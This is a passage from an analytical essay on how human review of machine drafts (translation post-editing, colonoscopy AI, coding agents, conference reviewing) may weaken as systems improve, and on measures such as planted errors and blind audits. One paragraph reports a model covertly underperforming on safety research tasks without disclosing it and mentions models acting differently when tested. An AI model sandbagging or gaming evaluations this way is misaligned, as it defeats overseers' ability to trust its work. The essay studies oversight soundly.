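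The 2012 thesis found the reverse, with 106 terminology errors in the machine-translated segments and 227 in those translated from scratch. Guerberof Arenas suggests that obvious mistakes in the machine draft may have prompted translators to consult the glossary. If so, a more fluent system could lead them to consult it less, even if it got no more terms right.

### Pay and status

People who say that post-editing deskills translators may mean that the work is worth less, that fewer people learn to translate, or that individual translators lose an ability. These are separate changes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

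Payment systems give translators good reason to worry about income. According to Guerberof Arenas's pilot study, clients tended to pay 60% of the full rate for fuzzy matches in the 80–90% range, assuming that these saved 40% of the work. After an allowance for the time needed to fix remaining errors, none of the eight translators gained that much. On average, they were 3% less productive with these matches than when translating from scratch.

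How a lower rate for machine translation post-editing affects hourly earnings depends on how much time the draft saves. Suppose a client pays 60% of the normal rate per word. At Terribile's average speed gain of 66%, a post-editor would earn about as much per hour as a translator, since 1.66 × 0.6 = 0.996. Hourly earnings would be 38% higher from English to French, but 44% lower from English to Swedish. Someone who often stopped to look things up would do worse than these figures suggest, because the recorded speeds leave out long pauses.

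Some companies instead base pay on edit distance, which measures how many characters the post-editor changed. In TranslateMedia's records, changes to the machine output were only a rough guide to time. Their correlation with post-editing speed was moderate (−0.37), and weaker (−0.19) when stored translations were included. Terribile calls this payment method unfair and warns that it may encourage deliberate over-editing. Post-editors also earn nothing under it for checking a sentence and finding it correct. They do more of this checking as systems improve, and Yamada's students reported no less effort with the better draft.

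Terribile notes that the international standard for post-editing expects a result comparable to human translation, but only the standard for human translation presents revision by a second person as a key step. A client who follows these standards could therefore have one fewer person checking a machine draft. The difference may reflect post-editing's lower status, or just the wish to save time.

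These sources explain how pay could fall, but they don't show how much translators' incomes have changed. Measuring that would require data on the same translators' earnings and hours over several years. Even with no loss of skill, translators could catch fewer errors if they make up for lower pay by spending less time on each page.

### Fewer newcomers

The evidence on recruitment is weaker. Lesznyák writes that machine translation was only beginning to spread in language pairs with Hungarian in 2019, when the researchers planned the Szeged project, and that human translation has since become increasingly marginal in many professional settings. If there is less paid human translation, fewer people may train for it, and beginners may get less practice. But a change in the type of work doesn't show how many people enter the profession, which would require figures on enrolment, first jobs and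 departures.

A change in recruitment could lower the average skill of translators without any of them getting worse. Suppose an agency has 100 translators who each catch 80% of the errors in a draft. Twenty retire, and the agency replaces them with people who have only done post-editing and who catch 60%. The average falls to 76%, although the other 80 translators are as good as before. An agency that looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that individual translators had lost skill.

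People who only post-edited were still rare in TranslateMedia's records. Of the 214 linguists who post-edited between 2019 and 2021, 197 (92%) also did human translation for the company, and some of the other 17 may have translated for other clients.

### Loss of unaided skill

The most serious charge against post-editing is that it erodes individual translators' skills, and this charge has the least evidence behind it. Lesznyák knows of no earlier study that followed the development of post-editing skill over time, and the Szeged study ends when the students graduate. Nobody seems to have measured over several years whether professional post-editors become worse at translating from scratch. Researchers have begun to look for this kind of loss among doctors and programmers, but their results can't show whether it happens to translators.

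Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice is a reason to expect post-editors to lose some translation skill, although they still write some sentences themselves. They write fewer when the draft is better, so the loss could be small with a poor system and larger with a good one.

TranslateMedia's records could provide a first test of whether post-editing weakens unaided skill. The company could compare the from-scratch translations of the 197 linguists who did both kinds of work with those of the 665 who only translated. If post-editing does weaken skill, revisers should have corrected the first group's translations more and more over time, especially those of people who post-edited a lot. But linguists who accept post-editing may differ from those who don't, and two and a half years may be too short to show a decline. A blind check of the translations would also be better than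 counting revisers' changes, some of which are matters of taste.

Lesznyák proposes testing professionals, preferably former participants in the Szeged study, which would extend the study's record into working life. The most useful comparison for measuring the effects of post-editing would be between graduates who mostly post-edit and graduates who mostly translate. Both groups would need to translate a passage from scratch and correct a draft, since people could improve at one while getting worse at the other.

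### Post-editing as a skill of its own

Many translation researchers describe post-editing as a separate skill, not a reduced form of translation. They say it includes knowing a system's typical errors, leaving acceptable sentences alone and judging when starting again would be quicker. On this view, a translator who moves to post-editing may be exchanging one kind of expertise for another.

The studies of trainees and professionals give this view some support. If Lesznyák is right that students handled terms badly because nobody had taught them where machine translation goes wrong, post-editing needs some training of its own. In De Almeida and O'Brien's small study, experienced translators tended to make changes based on taste, which also suggests that skilled translators do not automatically edit with restraint.

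But the two skills overlap, since the Szeged post-editors improved after a course that taught only translation. Post-editing technique also can't replace an understanding of the original. Some of Yamada's students noticed a mistranslation but did not know enough English to correct it.

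## Does this evidence carry over to overseeing more capable AI?

Language models now write software, draft research papers and carry out long tasks with little help, and people review the results much as indexers and translators review machine drafts. If the findings from those trades apply here too, they support a worrying argument:

1. Better machines leave fewer errors, and those that remain are harder to spot.
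2. Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of them.
3. Relying on machine drafts erodes the skill needed to catch errors, or prevents people from gaining it.
4. People will use AI for work in which the remaining errors are costly.
5. So human review weakens where it matters most.

Reviewers' detection rate can fall without any loss of skill, and the finished work may still improve, as it did in Yamada's study. A lower detection rate is dangerous if the machine makes serious errors about as often as before, as in the medicine leaflet example, or if people start giving it riskier work.

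### Better machines and longer tasks

Whether better machines leave fewer errors depends on what people ask them to do. Yamada kept the text the same when the translation system changed, but a company with a better coding agent may well give it bigger jobs.

METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put public models at up to 27 hours.

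By definition, a model fails half of the tasks at its limit. If a company always assigned its agent the longest jobs it could sometimes complete, many would fail however good the agent became, and the reviewer would have more work to search for each fault. Most users seem more cautious. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. Errors are probably getting rarer on routine jobs well within the limit.

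The errors that remain in code are probably harder to spot as well. A coding agent can run its program and fix whatever crashes before a person sees it, so the reviewer receives mostly faults that don't cause a crash, such as charging the wrong interest. These are easy to miss, like "coal scam" in a scanned newspaper, whereas a crash is as obvious as "tlie". The 36 people who oversaw a coding agent in the experiment described earlier missed faults of this kind.

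### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked for the user's permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit.

The approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests users catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and two users each approve 97%. One refuses the 10 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones they would rather handle differently. The other pays no attention and refuses 30 at random, which will usually include none of the harmful ones.

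Anthropic also compared manual review with auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead, and found that auto mode did as well or better on every measure. The company has a commercial interest in this finding, since business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. Still, the result suggests that having people approve actions one at a time is a fairly weak check.

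It doesn't show that the check used to be stronger, and the argument depends on that. The closest evidence is still the fall from 78% to 68% in Yamada's study, which was not statistically significant. Someone could repeat that exercise by giving similar programmers completed versions of the same task from an older and a newer coding agent.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still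 did some examinations without it.

The study compared unaided examinations in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

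Doctors call this percentage the adenoma detection rate, but its denominator includes patients who have no adenomas. If 40% of patients had adenomas, the share of those patients whom the doctors identified would have fallen from 71% to 56%.

The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have caused the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill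 in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

The examinations with AI give some support to the idea that something else changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the system arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that if using AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, trials that compare examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because the comparison group has got worse.

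The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

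In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on a system to spot growths practise spotting them less and may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. On this view, this shift in skill is unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills that doctors need when the system fails or misleads them. The study's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

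### Two studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other studies have looked for deskilling and found none.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. Okumura and colleagues studied a single centre in Japan that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part in that study.

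| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Examinations analysed | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013 | 4,712, half unaided |
| When researchers measured unaided performance | While AI was in use on other days | After AI was removed | While AI was in use in other rooms |
| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% for experienced doctors, 31.9% and 36.3% for inexperienced ones | No decline over three years |

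Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because their doctors had stopped using AI, so any harmful effect may have worn off. A habit that fades once the AI is removed would be easier to deal with than a lost skill. But this explanation doesn't fit the Japanese result, because the doctors in that study were still using AI in other rooms. Those doctors may have improved with practice over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

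The Norwegian study is also a weaker test of experienced doctors than it looks. The doctors' results did not improve when they had AI, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it. People who don't rely on a machine have little reason to lose skill through it. Even so, the study was large enough to rule out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 means no change. The Norwegian odds ratio for experienced doctors was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so a smaller fall remains possible.

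### Losing a skill and never gaining it

The Polish doctors learned colonoscopy long before they had AI. A trainee who starts with AI might never acquire the same skill, but testing this would need different evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, and argues that records of how people use AI at work mostly show the first. A firm could therefore see good results for years because its experienced staff were still catching the errors, while its newcomers learned too little, which is the same worry Bainbridge had about process plants.

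*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers were asked to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

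Programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or 15 percentage points (the paper says 17%). They were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the ability to find and explain faults. Reviewers of AI-written code need this ability most. Shen and Tamkin attribute the larger gap to the errors that programmers without AI had to fix by themselves.

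From screen recordings, they sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
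| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find faults or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, at least as high as the programmers without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the participants chose how to use the assistant. The stronger programmers may therefore have asked better questions, and those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling from the start.

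Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand over the whole problem, but objects to the finding on speed. About half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand, and the others were 25% faster than the programmers without AI. Goedecke adds that faster workers can do more tasks and may learn more in total. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would have to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The extra tasks might make up the difference in general familiarity with a codebase, but they are less likely to do so in debugging if the assistant deals with every error.

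The trial used an older model, GPT-4o, and quizzed participants right after no more than 35 minutes of learning. It can't show how programmers develop over a career. But it suggests that the problem also affects experienced programmers, since more than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years and AI users scored lower at every level of experience. Experienced reviewers also have to learn new tools and subjects, and may learn them less well with AI.

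The results for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors are less clear. They found more growths with AI than before it, but after AI was removed, their results were about where they had started, allowing for differences between individual doctors. Pedersen and colleagues describe this as neither a gain nor a loss. But the doctors had gained well over a year of experience by then, so one might have expected some improvement. The study had no group of trainees who never used AI, so it can't show whether AI slowed their learning.

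Some poor results without AI may reflect less effort more than a loss of skill. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, 85 of them with an AI assistant. After the researchers took it away, those 85 solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems. One sitting is too short to lose the ability to read, so they were probably making less effort. The Polish doctors may also have made less effort on days without AI.

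Measuring unaided skill is becoming harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings, and the researchers eventually used screen recordings to make sure people complied.

Programmers may provide evidence on long-term reliance sooner than translators. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. For nearly all the translators in Guerberof Arenas's larger study, post-editing made up no more than a quarter of their work.

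### How users of a coding agent change with experience

Anthropic's data on Claude Code show how oversight changes as people get used to an agent. New users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work.)

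The gradual rise in automatic approval may reflect complacency. Anthropic describes it as a sign of accumulating trust, and people can come to trust a machine too much if its failures are rare or go unnoticed.

Alternatively, users may have found a better way to supervise. Checking every file edit takes attention away from the few decisions that matter. Someone who knows where the agent tends to go wrong can let it work and step in at those points, much as an experienced text corrector knows which letters the software confuses. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation, since users who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more.

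However, the interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while one who has turned on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise just because people changed the setting. The Decoder also concludes from the size of the increase that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

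Other factors could have contributed to the rise in automatic approval. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to choose the setting they preferred. The product improved, and experienced users gave it more ambitious tasks. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave more trusting users in the data.

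To choose between the two readings, we need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users stopped. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 40 of 1,000 turns. A new user interrupts 50 times and stops 20 of these mistakes. An experienced user interrupts 90 times, but might stop 30 mistakes or only 10, depending on how often they interrupted because they had changed their mind. Counts of interruptions, like counts of edits in translation, don't measure the share of mistakes caught.

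### Twice as many papers to check

The argument leaves out how much work reviewers have to check, which can grow even if each piece is as good as before. In theoretical computer science, for example, Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to those at major conferences, are becoming more common.

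STOC, one of those conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 listed 1,665 submissions. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the experimental rules for 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

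If the reviewers' total hours stay the same, each paper now gets about half as much time. Suppose one paper in 20 has a serious error and reviewers catch 75% of these errors. With 800 papers, they miss 10. With 1,665 papers, they miss 21 at the same detection rate, or 33 if the shorter time lowers that rate to 60%. AI may not account for the whole increase in submissions. The committee could also recruit more reviewers or have AI do some of the checking.

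An author who submits a proof written by AI is also its first reviewer, and the video requirement tests whether that reviewer understood it. ICLR, a machine learning conference, has instead limited submissions from teams that supply no reviewers. In the previous year it rejected a quarter of papers from such teams without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of its programme committee. The organisers said that many of the papers from teams without reviewers were nevertheless excellent.

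### Where the remaining errors are costly

People already use AI where mistakes are serious, as the colonoscopy studies show. The evidence is more mixed for agents that act by themselves. Anthropic found uses ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage, but software development was by far the most common, and only 0.8% of the actions it examined appeared irreversible.

Even at that rate, an agent that takes a million actions takes 8,000 that nobody can undo. Many of these will be harmless, such as sending a routine email, but some reversible mistakes will do damage before anyone reverses them. The premise is probably right about where AI is heading, but it describes only a small part of what agents do now.

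Review might weaken less in dangerous work than in routine work. People may check more carefully when they are accountable for the result, and an organisation can spend more on checking a medicine leaflet than on checking a blog post. But high stakes don't guarantee careful checking. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed more of the added cancers in the clinic, where they had every reason to believe the patients were real, than in a study session.

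The conclusion that review weakens where it matters most is therefore plausible but unproven. The best-supported part is that people learn less from a task when they rely on AI to do it. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker, and nobody has shown that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in dangerous work as AI improves.

### What a translator has that an overseer may lack

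Overseeing advanced AI is in some ways harder than post-editing. A translator has the original text and could have translated it unaided, so they can settle any doubt about a sentence by reading the source. Someone who asks an agent to design a new algorithm has no original to compare it with, and may not be able to design one themselves. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Such users can often tell whether a program does what they wanted, but not whether it stores passwords safely.

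One student in Yamada's exercise noticed a mistranslation but did not know enough English to correct it. This is the closest parallel in the older trades to overseeing advanced AI, where reviewers could be in that position most of the time. Detection rates from translation may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in work they could not have done themselves.

Translation errors are also not strategic. A translation system omits a "not" because it has processed the sentence badly, and it would do so whether or not anyone was going to check. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when matched coding tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

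Work of this sort is hard to catch because it need not contain a mistake. The reviewer sees a mediocre result and would need a better one to compare it with, just as someone searching MEDLINE can't see that a heading is missing. Audits also become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A library can check a random sample of records and assume the rest are similar, but such a model's test results are weaker evidence about its other work.

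### Checks that translators don't have

Other differences favour the person overseeing AI. A programmer can run code against tests, which isn't possible with a translation, and fatigue or boredom doesn't make tests less accurate when errors are rare. A mathematician can ask for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether the theorem is the one they wanted to prove, instead of looking for gaps in the reasoning.

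Tests help only with the faults they cover, which is why generic checks were not enough in the coding-agent experiment. There is a further risk when a programmer has an agent write both the program and its tests. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the program may pass because the tests are based on the same misunderstanding.

AI can also help with the checking itself. STOC 2026 offered authors an automated review of their papers, and Feige expects AI tools to make reviewing faster and better. In the highlighting experiment, translators who saw highlights corrected more of the planted errors. The limits of highlighting may carry over too. A second model trained on similar data could miss the same errors as the first, and people might look less closely at whatever it doesn't flag.

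This kind of help matters for the argument because a team can catch more errors even if its human reviewers catch fewer. Suppose reviewers' detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, but an automatic check now removes half of the errors before the reviewers start. If the check removes easy and hard errors alike, 20% of errors get past both, the same share as before. If it mostly removes errors that the reviewers would have caught anyway, as in the subject headings example, the share will be higher.

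### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

European law already relies on human review of AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
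- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

These duties do not apply yet. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, lists article 14 among the provisions whose dates the European Commission proposed to change. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. A system that marks growths during a colonoscopy would normally fall in the later group.

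The article is right to address automation bias, but people can be aware of the bias and still show it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. The article also sets no error-detection rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. A company could therefore train its staff about automation bias, give them a stop button and still not know how many of the system's errors they catch.

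Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. But if both start from the machine's proposed match, they can make the same mistake, as can two volunteers correcting the same scanned text.

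## Measures that could keep reviewers competent

An organisation that relies on human review can measure how many errors its reviewers catch, give them regular practice, change how it pays them or change what they have to check. Airports, airlines and mathematicians have tried some of these measures on a larger scale than libraries or translation agencies.

### Planting errors in everyday work

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, which hardly ever appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the alarm button, the software reveals whether it had inserted a threat, and if so the screener checks the image again without it. The software also records every hit and miss. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must, at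 many airports, retrain and pass a test before returning to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw between July 2015 and June 2019. The average hit rate rose over the four years to around 90%. Few other records follow detection for so long, but the rise is hard to interpret. Screeners may have improved through experience and training, or the airport may have hired better ones. Screeners may also have come to recognise the images, since the airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and the average screener saw 345 insertions every six months. Every screener worked with inserted threats, so the record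 can't show whether inserting them improved detection.

Planting errors makes errors less rare, and experiments give some reason to expect that this would help reviewers catch them. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's study, people missed 7% of targets when the target frequency was 50%, and 30% when it was 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. For about half of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials, each with a T and followed by feedback. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials with the extra trials than without them, and raised no more false alarms.

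In a second experiment the target could be a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A translation agency that planted only wrong numbers might therefore make its translators better at finding wrong numbers but do little to help them find missing negations.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image. Feedback can even do harm. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which people became more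 reluctant to report rare targets when told after every trial whether they were right, probably because this taught them how rare the targets were. An organisation could reduce this risk by giving feedback only on the planted errors.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of an airport's images, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through solid objects, and others were in places a terrorist wouldn't hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These flaws may not change the overall score much. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8% without badly aligned threats, which are easier to find.

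The gap between inserted threats and real objects is larger. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who did well on the inserted threats tended to do well on these covert tests too, so the inserted threats were useful for comparing screeners. But they overstated how many real prohibited items screeners would find.

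For text, the most realistic planted errors are ones the machine has made. An agency could collect mistakes that audits found in earlier drafts and put them into similar sentences. This would leave out the kinds of error that nobody had noticed. The agency would also have to remove every planted error after the review, or one that the reviewer missed could end up in a medicine leaflet.

Planted errors can show fairly quickly that a team has got worse, but finding out which members have takes much longer because each person sees so few of them. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 planted errors in each period. At two a day per reviewer, a team of 15 would see that many in two weeks, while one reviewer would need about seven months.

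Airports have the same difficulty, even with hundreds of inserted threats per screener. According to Buser and colleagues, a score with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, should have a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that level took 159 inserted threats per screener in the first six months of the study. In the last six months it took 324, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many. The number rose because most screeners did so well that their scores were hard to tell apart.

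Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI companies plant flaws in the work of their own AI agents, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

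### Regular work without the machine

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift, much as airline pilots switch off the automation to stay in practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were still good, even among those who said they seldom practised, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*. They had lost some mental skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

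Evidence on manual control is mixed. *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which 126 randomly selected pilots flew a landing approach by hand, concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills. In another study, which the Flight Safety Foundation also reports, pilots thought they were still highly skilled but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Asking reviewers whether they have kept their skills is therefore no substitute for testing them.

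None of these studies randomly assigned pilots to extra practice, so they can't show how much practice is enough. Translating a contract or indexing an article is more like working out an aircraft's position than holding the aircraft steady, so reviewers may need more practice than the results on manual control suggest. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 study in which pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Nobody seems to have tested whether regular unaided work keeps reviewers competent in a library or translation agency.

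The cost in output is easy to estimate:

share of output lost = share of time spent unaided × (1 − 1 ÷ speed with the machine relative to speed without it)

At TranslateMedia, post-editing was on average 1.66 times as fast as translating unaided. A post-editor there who translated unaided one day in ten would produce about 4% less. If the machine made people ten times as fast, the loss would be 9%. Practice reduces output more as machines improve, but the percentage lost can't exceed the percentage of time spent practising.

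Unaided work also provides new records for testing the machine. The National Library of Medicine has nearly run out of new human-indexed articles to test its neural system against. If its curators indexed ten randomly chosen articles a day from scratch, the library would gain about 2,500 test records a year, along with some of the examples its system needs for new headings. Another curator could correct the machine's drafts of the same articles, and comparing the two records would reveal errors that the second curator had missed.

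The main danger is that people will avoid the practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the obstacles to manual flying. A translator whose employer records words per hour has a similar reason to avoid unaided days, so the employer should leave those days out of its productivity figures. Some people will use the machine anyway, as Shen and Tamkin's first participants did.

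### Blind audits of a random sample

Many organisations save time by having people check only the items that software flags as risky, so errors in the rest can go unnoticed. If an agency produces 10,000 records a year and its software flags 500 of them, nobody checks the other 9,500.

| Records with an error | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (500 records) | 100 | 50 |
| Not flagged (9,500 records) | 285 | 475 |
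| Total | 385 | 525 |

If reviewers checked only the flagged records and caught 90% of the errors there, they would have found 90 errors last year and 45 this year. The total number of errors rose by more than a third, and the number remaining after review rose from 295 to 480, but to the agency errors would appear to have halved.

An audit of 400 randomly chosen unflagged records last year would probably have found about 12 errors, enough to show that the flags were missing a few hundred. Detecting the rise from 3% to 5% would take an audit of about 1,500 records each year.

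AI companies rely heavily on flags. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that the company's monitors check 50 to 100 million transcripts of AI agents' work a week on its most-used internal platform. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 of these, and people read about 50. Reading some unflagged transcripts at random would help show how often the monitors miss something, but it would not be a good way to find very rare problems. If one transcript in 100,000 were seriously harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none 99% of the time. An organisation therefore needs both kinds of check. MEDLINE's curators do roughly this by combining targeted review with a daily random sample.

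To avoid repeating the first reviewer's oversights, the auditor should work out an answer before seeing the machine's, as the librarians did in the 2025 MEDLINE audit. The organisation can then use the two-reader formula to estimate how many errors both people missed. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judgement in science that likewise establishes the answer independently before introducing a known error.

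Blind audits take a lot of work because someone has to do the original task again. In subject indexing, a third person must also decide which differences are errors. For a coding job that takes a skilled programmer 27 hours, a full blind audit would take about 27 hours to produce a single result.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes an alternative that would require fewer resources from AI companies. The companies would randomly sample AI-written research output and record any defects found, whether a person had reviewed the output, and whether each defect was found during review, after review or only once the output was in use. This would show which kinds of review let the most known defects through, but it would miss defects that nobody discovers.

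### Paying for checking

Paying reviewers by the item rewards them for checking less. If an agency pays €5 per record, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each earns €30 an hour, and one who spends six minutes earns €50. Unless someone traces missed errors back to the reviewer, the faster one can miss more without penalty. An agency that pays nothing for reviewing exact matches from a translation memory has in effect chosen to leave them unchecked, and telling the client so would be more honest.

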